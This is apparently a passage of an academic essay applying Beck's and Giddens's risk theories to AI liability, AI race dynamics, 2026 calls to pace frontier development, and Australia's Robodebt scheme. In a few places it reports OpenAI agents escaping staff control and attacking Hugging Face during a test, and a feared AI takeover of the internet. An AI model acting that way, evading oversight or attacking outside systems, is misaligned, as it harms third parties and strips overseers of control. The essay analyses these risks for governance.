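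A family in the Raines' position could benefit considerably. The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as death, and a court could order the company to disclose its internal tests if the family's claim was plausible. The burden would then fall on the side with more knowledge, as the lawmakers intended. The National Law Review quotes their reason, that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person".

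But the word "likely" limits how much this helps. If it means a probability above 50 per cent, a patient in the district with ten plants, whose chance is 44 per cent, still gets nothing. The directive also keeps a form of Beck's latent side effect, since a company escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The company has to prove this, however, which would be hard for AI developers who have published long lists of possible dangers.

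The EU's AI Act should eventually strengthen the presumptions. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and medicine, to manage risks, keep records and assess their products before selling them. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay also weakens the liability law, because until the duties apply, victims cannot point to a breach of them as a reason to presume a defect.

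### Harm with many authors

The directive works well when the companies form a chain. If a defective model makes a defective medical app give dangerous advice, the patient can recover full compensation from either company, and neither can reduce its liability by blaming someone outside the chain. The directive works less well when companies act in parallel, because the patient has to connect each of them to the same damage. Yokkaichi and *Sindell* are better models for those cases.

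None of these liability rules covers the scenario in which employers all use the same algorithm to avoid applicants who resemble past offenders. The directive does not cover a lost job, and no single product need be defective. European discrimination law already shifts part of the burden of proof to employers, but it covers grounds such as race and sex, not resemblance to offenders. Courts would be even less able to compensate people for gradual disempowerment. *Climate Change and the German Law of Torts* quotes a description of climate change as the "paradigmatic anti-tort", a problem so widely shared that everyone and no one is responsible, and the phrase fits these cases at least as well.

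Requiring proof of safety before release doesn't solve the problem either if regulators examine each product alone. Suppose five developers each apply to release a system with a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster that would do 99 units of harm. One system alone brings 1 unit of benefit, so the threshold is 1 per cent and every application passes. But the systems do much the same work, so all five together bring only 1.5 units of benefit. That puts the threshold for the group at about 1.5 per cent, while the chance of at least one disaster is almost 2.5 per cent, so releasing all five would on average do more harm than good.

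Governments avoided this mistake with CFCs. No refrigerator maker could have damaged the ozone layer much alone, and the Montreal Protocol limited each country's total production and consumption rather than requiring a safety assessment of each refrigerator. A similar limit for AI would have to apply to something inspectors could measure as easily as tonnes of gas. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but developers could get around such a limit by training more efficiently, as they can with California's SB 53.

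## The juggernaut image and AI competition

A limit on computing power would help only if governments can still steer AI development, and Giddens doubts that anyone fully steers modern technology. In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens (1990) compares modern life to riding a juggernaut, "a runaway engine of enormous power". People acting together can drive it to some extent, but it may rush out of their control. It crushes those who resist and sometimes swerves in directions nobody foresaw. He adds that the ride can be exhilarating, which Beck's discussion of toxins and reactors mostly leaves out.

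Giddens offered the juggernaut in place of two older images. Max Weber pictured modernity as a steel-hard cage of bureaucratic routine, which Giddens thinks leaves out how much freedom people find inside large organizations. Karl Marx pictured a monster that people could tame because they had made it. Giddens is less hopeful, since people can build something without being able to control it, but he does not think they have lost control altogether. UMSL's *Analyzing Modernity*, a page of university teaching notes, leaves out this remaining control when it presents the image as meaning that modernity is out of control.

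### Four institutional dimensions

Giddens admits that the juggernaut image is inaccurate in one respect, because modernity is not a single integrated machine. In his account, it has four institutional dimensions, which push and pull against one another.

| Dimension | What it means | Gravest risk | Part in AI competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Firms compete in markets to accumulate capital | Economic growth collapses | Developers compete for customers and investors |
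| Industrialism | People use machinery to transform nature | Ecological disaster | Companies build data centres and power plants |
| Surveillance | States and other organizations gather information and supervise people | Totalitarian rule | AI makes it cheaper to watch whole populations |
| Military power | States control the means of violence | Nuclear or other large-scale war | Governments want AI weapons before their rivals have them |

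Beck concentrates on industry and its profits, whereas Giddens gives equal weight to surveillance and armies. This matters for AI because a remedy in one dimension may do nothing in another. For example, an American law could end the commercial race between OpenAI and Anthropic without making the Pentagon any less worried about China.

### Why the juggernaut is hard to steer

Enlightenment thinkers expected knowledge to make the world predictable and controllable. Giddens gives four main reasons why it has not.

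The first is design faults, a term he applies to social arrangements as well as machines. California alleges that OpenAI tested its hacking agents in a flawed environment, which would be an ordinary design fault. The clause that let OpenAI relax its safety framework if a rival was careless was arguably a social design fault, because it could have let carelessness spread from one company to another.

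Even a well-designed system can go wrong through operator failure. Giddens's example is Chernobyl, and he thinks good training can make such mistakes rare but never impossible. An example from AI is that OpenAI's staff did not notice they had lost control of their agents. As companies use AI agents to supervise other agents, operator failure will merge with the first category, design faults, because an operator's mistake may then be a fault in the operator's design.

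Giddens considers unintended consequences more important than either. Giddens (1984) had already argued that they limit what people can know about their own actions. However good a system is, its effects depend on everything else that people are doing. Anthropic's attempt to influence its rivals is an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company pulls its rivals along. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says the rivals then become much more interested in that practice. But he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

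The last reason is that knowledge about society changes the society it describes, as when people consider the divorce rate before marrying. If laboratories learn that AI may soon automate AI research, each has a reason to do it first, which could make the forecast come true sooner. The same forecast led the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* to ask for ways to slow down. Nobody could have predicted from the forecast alone which reaction would be stronger.

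Giddens adds that people have unequal power and different values, so they would disagree about where to steer even if steering were easy. Yet he insists that none of this is a reason to "give up in our attempts to steer the juggernaut". He recommends "utopian realism", which means imagining better futures but working only towards those that existing institutions could bring about. He warns that moral conviction can be dangerous if people ignore how others will respond, and gives nuclear deterrence as his example.

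Giddens called his 1999 BBC Reith Lectures *Runaway World*, dropping the question mark from *A Runaway World?*, the title of the anthropologist Edmund Leach's 1967 Reith Lectures. Nevertheless, he said that people could and must find ways to bring the runaway world to heel, even though they would never be masters of their own history.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They tried to work out how much danger competition adds and which changes would reduce it, which cannot be learned from an image like the juggernaut.

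There are *n* teams. Each has a random ability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

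Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount *d*. The cut raises its chance of winning by about *d*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous. That costs it *d* if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the average cost is *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

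*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own choice, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

More rivals lower safety because each team still benefits as much from cutting corners but is less likely to face the consequences. A team that is one of five will probably lose, so it seldom has to live with the result of its own carelessness.

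If each team knows only its own ability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), so weaker teams take more risk, and stronger teams cut safety to stay ahead of them. If all teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 2 and enmity is at its maximum.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
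|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that information makes the race more dangerous. The reason is clearest in the last row. A leader that knows it is only 0.1 ahead must cut its safety to 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that is 1.5 ahead can be completely safe, but it could have been completely safe with a lead of 1, so the rest of its advantage is wasted. Close races therefore add more danger than comfortable ones remove. (The pattern has exceptions. When teams are less hostile and ability matters little, knowing everyone's ability can be safer than knowing only one's own.)

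Enmity between teams also matters a great deal. If five teams know nothing about anyone's ability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

The model allows only one race and one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, one reader suggested adding a government regulator. The same discussion suggests that teams may need some safety to succeed at all, since a system has to work reliably in the real world, in which case some precautions would help a team win. The most important omission is that teams cannot make agreements, because information that is dangerous in an unrestrained race is essential for checking whether rivals have kept a promise.

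Giddens's account covers some of what Armstrong and colleagues take for granted. They treat the number of teams and the level of enmity as fixed, but investors fund new teams, and military rivalry makes governments more hostile. They also assume that a team that builds a safe AI gets what it wanted, while for Giddens the unintended consequences would continue after the race ended. However, their model shows that merging two laboratories might reduce the danger and that publishing everyone's progress might increase it, which nobody could learn from the image of a juggernaut.

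### Faster models and calls to slow down

By late 2026, the leading developers were calling for restraint while speeding up. In September, Anthropic's chief wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

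Data from OpenAI support the claim about speed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, presents a measure called log-perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text after its first stage of training. Lower scores are better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the scores of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, scores fall as much in about seven weeks as they used to in a year. The faster trend covers less than a year, so it may not last.

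The calls for restraint did not stop new releases. OpenAI was planning a broad release of Astra in the month Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's September essay, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the month of Amodei's second essay. The releases were not quite hypocritical, because Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, not as halting training. But that definition is so loose that it is hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone has slowed down.

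Amodei proposed three steps in September. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In November, he outlined legislation that would add speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

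Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. Pachocki suggested "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they had better ways of understanding and monitoring AI. The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.71. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, so the second model would seem close to the limit and the first far from it. Developers could solve this by measuring error per character on a shared text, but OpenAI's published scores come from its own private code.

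Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could stay within the limit and put its effort into that second stage, much as Giddens's fourth reason would suggest.

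A combination of measures would be harder to evade. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

But publishing such figures can help competitors. Pachocki acknowledged this and decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic was more cautious when it let METR study how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. The race model partly supports both decisions, since secrecy is safer unless there is an agreement, which requires openness. Evaluators inside the companies are a promising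 compromise, because they could check whether a company has kept its promise without showing its rivals how close they are.

### Washington and Beijing

An agreement among American companies would not bind their Chinese competitors. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allows.

If American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese ones keep going at full speed, the Americans would lose their lead in nine months by stopping completely, or in eighteen by working at half speed. Either way, they gain nine months in total for safety work. They could gain more if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow Chinese progress too.

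At a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But on 29 September, the White House presented six American technology companies with a voluntary accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, be optimistic and police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president did not want to cooperate with China on AI safety.

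Trump's position seemed to soften when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. He said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it. A hotline is useful in a crisis, as Kennedy and Khrushchev understood, but it does not slow the competition.

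### Who drives and who profits

Giddens took the juggernaut image from the Hindu festival at Puri, where a huge car carries the god Jagannath through the streets, and repeated the old story that worshippers threw themselves under it. Thousands of people pull the car with ropes, and it stops when they stop. That makes it a better picture of AI development than a runaway machine, except that a few people have far more control over AI development than everyone else.

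In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that nothing about its future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

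Giddens's book gives some support to both men. He writes that good social changes often require power that only the privileged hold, which is a reason to welcome Amodei's help. But he also thinks it is shortsighted to expect powerful organizations to support changes that might undermine their own position. So Amodei's proposals deserve attention, and someone else should decide whether Anthropic has met them.

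The claim that "we cannot stop" can also be an excuse. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, who have more influence over the pace than almost anyone else. The claim is plausible, since one developer's restraint may do little to reduce the total risk, but being unable to stop alone is very different from being unable to stop at all. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their calls were probably an attempt at regulatory capture.

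A company could answer Sacks without taking the whole risk itself by publishing a specific limit and promising to obey it as soon as its main rivals did the same. The company would lose nothing if they refused, and the offer would show which of them had refused. The companies may need the government's help even for this because, as Amodei notes, some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

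### CFCs, missiles and germs

Governments have jointly restrained dangerous technologies before, and the best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Its members have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

CFCs were easier to restrain than AI for several reasons. A small number of companies made most of them, and DuPont, the largest, supported international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so they had little to gain by staying out. Above all, violations could be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China the following year, and emissions soon fell.

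Arms control is a closer parallel because the parties were enemies. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But the missile treaty collapsed in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

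These successes refute the claim that nobody can restrain a dangerous technology, but they depended on each side being able to check what the other was doing. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. It could do this because the treaty had no inspections and a germ laboratory is much easier to hide than a missile. AI falls between the two. A large data centre is easy to find from its buildings and power supply, but an inspector outside cannot tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

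## Sociological studies of algorithms and AI since 2015

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting people's communications on a huge scale, partly from American technology companies. Beck, then near the end of his life, responded in *The Digital Freedom Risk* by adding the loss of freedom through control of people's data to his list of global risks. He was concerned with a danger that, like the activity inside a data centre, shows no outward sign.

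### A harm that "does not hurt"

Beck points out that surveillance would have no equivalent of the Chernobyl explosion, which led people to argue about nuclear power. The catastrophe would be complete control over everyone's information, and people would notice that control less as it became more complete. They learned of the danger only because one insider told them.

Beck adds that a violation of freedom "does not hurt" as a flood or a disease does, and that young people seem not to fear it. He considers it the most fragile of the global risks because the public can so easily forget it. In LSE's *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck* (2014), he warned that people might not recognize a global state of surveillance until it was too late.

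Harm that people do not feel changes Beck's theory more than he admits. The parents in *Risk Society* could hear their children coughing. If people feel no damage, harm does not lead to protest in the usual way, much as in gradual disempowerment.

Beck also argued that the institutions meant to protect privacy "fail, even if they work". The German constitution guarantees the secrecy of telecommunications, but German courts have little power over data that leaves the country. He thought governments could not be relied on to keep the danger visible, since they were doing the spying. He wanted a global human right to data protection and a duty for employees of digital companies to resist abuses. *The Metamorphosis of the World*, published in 2016 after his death, takes up the same theme.

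European courts have since protected personal data better than he expected. In October 2015, the EU's highest court struck down the agreement under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, in a case that the Austrian activist Max Schrems had based on Snowden's disclosures. In 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros over later transfers. But each time the court struck down an agreement, officials negotiated a replacement, and companies kept sending data to the United States.

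### Giddens in the House of Lords

Giddens, a Labour peer, sat on the House of Lords committee on AI that reported in April 2018. The committee proposed five principles, which he presented in the *Washington Post* as a Magna Carta for the digital age. Under these principles, AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and respect privacy. Everyone should receive the education to flourish alongside AI, and no AI should have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

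The committee also considered the problem of responsibility that Giddens had lectured on twenty years earlier. It could not tell whether existing law would cover harm from a system that changes as it learns, and it asked the Law Commission to investigate. Yet it advised against a general AI law at that stage, which fits Giddens's doubts about precaution.

A charter like this does not change Beck's relations of definition. Someone refused a loan by an unintelligible program could quote the second principle, but the charter does not settle who has to prove the harm or who pays.

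### Risky people and connected machines

The sociologist Deborah Lupton set out the idea of a "digital risk society" in a 2016 handbook chapter, arguing that digital technology exposes users to risks and also helps organizations decide which people count as risky. For example, police in Chicago used an algorithm to list people likely to be involved in shootings. Researchers at RAND found in 2016 that people on an early version of the list were no more likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

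Lupton adds to Beck here because Beck's experts measured chimneys and soil, whereas the Chicago police measured people and treated them as the source of danger. But her concept could not show whether the list worked, which the RAND researchers found out by using a comparison group.

Curran, who had earlier criticized Beck on class, argues in a 2023 article on the digital economy that companies profit from collecting more data and connecting more devices, which allows a failure or attack in one place to spread to many others. He calls this systemic digital risk. The following year, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they belonged to organizations that many others depended on.

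The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) how small failures spread through tightly connected systems. Curran adds a reason for companies to keep connecting them, which gives his argument more content than most applications of Beck's theory.

### Conceptual work on AI

White and Lidskog (2021), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that regulators should plan for things nobody knows about AI. They describe a student's model that was supposed to recognize photographs of animals but had learned to detect blurred backgrounds, because photographers often blur the scenery behind an animal. Anyone who tested it only on similar photographs would have thought it worked.

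White and Lidskog give three reasons why research will never remove such ignorance. Nobody can test every situation before releasing a system, new findings raise new questions, and some surprises are impossible to anticipate. They conclude that the places where people use AI need safeguards to limit the damage, and that some systems, such as predictive policing, may not be worth fixing. This is sensible advice, but they base it on a review of existing research and don't use Beck or Giddens.

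Two more recent articles do start from Beck. Baş (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human and Society*, argues that AI could weaken people's ability to think for themselves and replace human relationships with relationships between people and machines. He calls his approach descriptive and does not measure either change. He takes from Beck mainly the idea that people endanger themselves with what they make, which would apply equally to older technologies such as gunpowder.

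In *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor*, Saponaro (2026) argues that Beck's view of risk is too centred on humans. He calls the danger a "post-human risk" because a chatbot produces text that nobody wrote. He also worries that people will treat chatbots as companions and absorb mainstream opinions from them. Researchers could test whether this happens.

The first idea is less convincing. OpenAI trained ChatGPT and decided what it may say, as Saponaro's own discussion of its content rules shows. One of his sources for those rules is ChatGPT itself, which is unreliable on company policy. Calling the risk post-human also gives developers an excuse some already use. White and Lidskog cite a study by Orr and Davis in which AI professionals would not accept full responsibility for their systems and presented themselves as mediators between users, regulators and the technology.

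### Blaming the nearest human

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish contributed a more testable idea, the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) discuss Elish's example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that the autopilot had behaved as its certificate required and that no certificate covered how well pilots and automation worked together, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

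Beck expects nobody to answer for a harm, whereas Elish expects someone who had little control to answer for it. The Uber crash fits Elish's account better, since prosecutors charged only the safety driver. But the driver was not simply a scapegoat, and calling someone a moral crumple zone requires evidence that others had more control and escaped blame.

Kroll and colleagues draw on safety science, the study of how accidents happen in complex systems. They list six lessons that AI developers have not learned from past disasters:

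1. Organizations underestimate risks.
2. Incentives such as growth and profit override safety.
3. Constant rushing uses up safety margins.
4. Employees hide bad news, or managers ignore it.
5. Safe components do not guarantee a safe system.
6. Designers push responsibility onto operators and users.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that people usually knew of the hazards before a disaster and did not act, which is hard to reconcile with Beck's idea of latent side effects. For example, when a test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rising rates helped cause its collapse. Kroll and colleagues sometimes defend operators too strongly. They write that investigators found no departure from procedure at Chernobyl, but the international experts who shifted much of the blame to the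 reactor's design in 1992 still criticized some of the operators' actions.

### Robodebt and the number 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these ideas because inquiries and courts have examined it closely. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains the method. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. The Department of Human Services took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone whose average was higher had to explain the difference or repay the supposed debt.

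Suppose a woman works for half the year and earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight. She then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights. Under a simplified benefit rule, she receives 500 dollars a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 100. Her income for the year is 26,000 dollars, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned that much every fortnight would receive only 50 dollars in benefits, so she appears to have been overpaid by 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights. The department sends her a bill for 5,850 dollars, although she owes nothing.

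A man who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, and hid it while claiming benefits for 13 fortnights, would really owe 5,850 dollars. His tax record would show the same 26,000 dollars as hers, so the department could not tell them apart without more evidence. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and The Conversation reports that about 5 per cent of people on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year.

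Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, says the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. It recovered about 751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each, sometimes by taking money from their bank accounts. He also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. Beck's remark that digital harm does not hurt is therefore true of some surveillance but badly wrong about what a government can do with the data.

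### Who relied on whom

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. In 2014, Social Services obtained legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, received a brief that also raised the need for new legislation. But the proposal that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March did not mention averaging or the legal problem.

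Almost everyone involved could say that they had relied on someone else. Some Human Services staff believed that the scheme was no different from the older practice of averaging income by hand as a last resort. Human Services had assured Social Services officials that it would not use averaging. Morrison relied on his department's sign-off for the scheme, which was one of 51 proposals, and the committee mostly read summaries. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after public complaints, received a misleading account from Social Services, and found the scheme consistent with the law. This looks much like Beck's circle of farmers, companies and ministries, except that officials knew that some of the assurances they gave were false.

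The rules of proof also protected the scheme. According to LSJ, the scheme shifted the burden of proof from the government to welfare recipients, who might need to find payslips from as far back as 2010. Beck had proposed shifting the burden in the opposite direction. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. But the department did not appeal, and the rulings were unpublished and did not bind it in other cases, so it could continue billing other people after losing a case.

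### Two findings of corruption

Four official proceedings then dealt with who was responsible:

| Proceeding | Whom it blamed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Commission, July 2023 | Ministers and senior officials | It referred six people to the anti-corruption commission |
| Public Service Commission, September 2024 | 12 officials, for 97 breaches of the code of conduct | Penalties only for those still employed |
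| National Anti-Corruption Commission, March 2026 | Two of the six | No prosecutions |
| Federal Court, June 2026 | The scheme's authors and promoters | The government pays 475 million dollars in compensation |

The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel", according to QLS Proctor. In her sealed chapter on the six people, Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had been knowingly involved in misleading the cabinet committee.

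The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed about four of the six, including Campbell and Morrison. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging was central to it. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Both had retired. The commission referred neither for prosecution, partly because key admissions they made under its power to compel answers are not admissible in a criminal trial.

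Beach was harsher about the group as a whole, writing of a "contumelious disregard of individual rights". But he was approving a settlement, so no trial decided whether officials had abused their powers. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars, more than the debts it had claimed. About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says those who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

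### Bad officials or bad institutions?

A much simpler explanation than Beck's, that identifiable officials broke the rules, accounts well for how Robodebt began. If Withnell had told the truth, Social Services would probably have insisted on new legislation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme. Robodebt therefore fails the one-agent test for structural risk.

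But two people's deceptions in 2015 and 2017 do not fully explain why the scheme lasted more than four years. The commission also blames a rushed timetable, a senior manager who put unreasonable pressure on staff, and "profound ignorance of social security law" in the branch that designed the scheme. The first two are closer to Kroll and colleagues' lessons than to anything in Beck. The ignorance also differs from the kind White and Lidskog describe, because Robodebt used simple division rather than machine learning, and officials could have asked a lawyer about the law.

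Elish's concept fits only if it is extended to welfare recipients, who were held responsible for the department's calculations for four years. Junior staff did not take most of the blame. Beck's theory is best at explaining how responsibility passed from office to office, and why taxpayers paid for the harm while the people who designed the scheme faced very few consequences. It is weaker at explaining how the scheme ended. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from one woman, Deanna Amato, was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone.

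Most sociologists who apply Beck to AI choose an example that fits his theory and describe it in his terms, without comparing his explanation with others in this way. This makes the theory little more than a label. A better test would compare several schemes. If organized irresponsibility keeps harmful schemes going, schemes that divide responsibility between departments should last longer than those run by one agency.

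From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that automatically accused people of fraud. A later review found that 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong. The agency stopped the automatic decisions after about 22 months, compared with 52 months for Australia's Robodebt. Beck's theory would suggest that Michigan stopped sooner because a single agency ran the system, but the timing of lawsuits may explain the difference better. In both places, the practice ended within a year of the first major challenge in a federal court, which came about 18 months after the system started in Michigan and after three and a half years in Australia.
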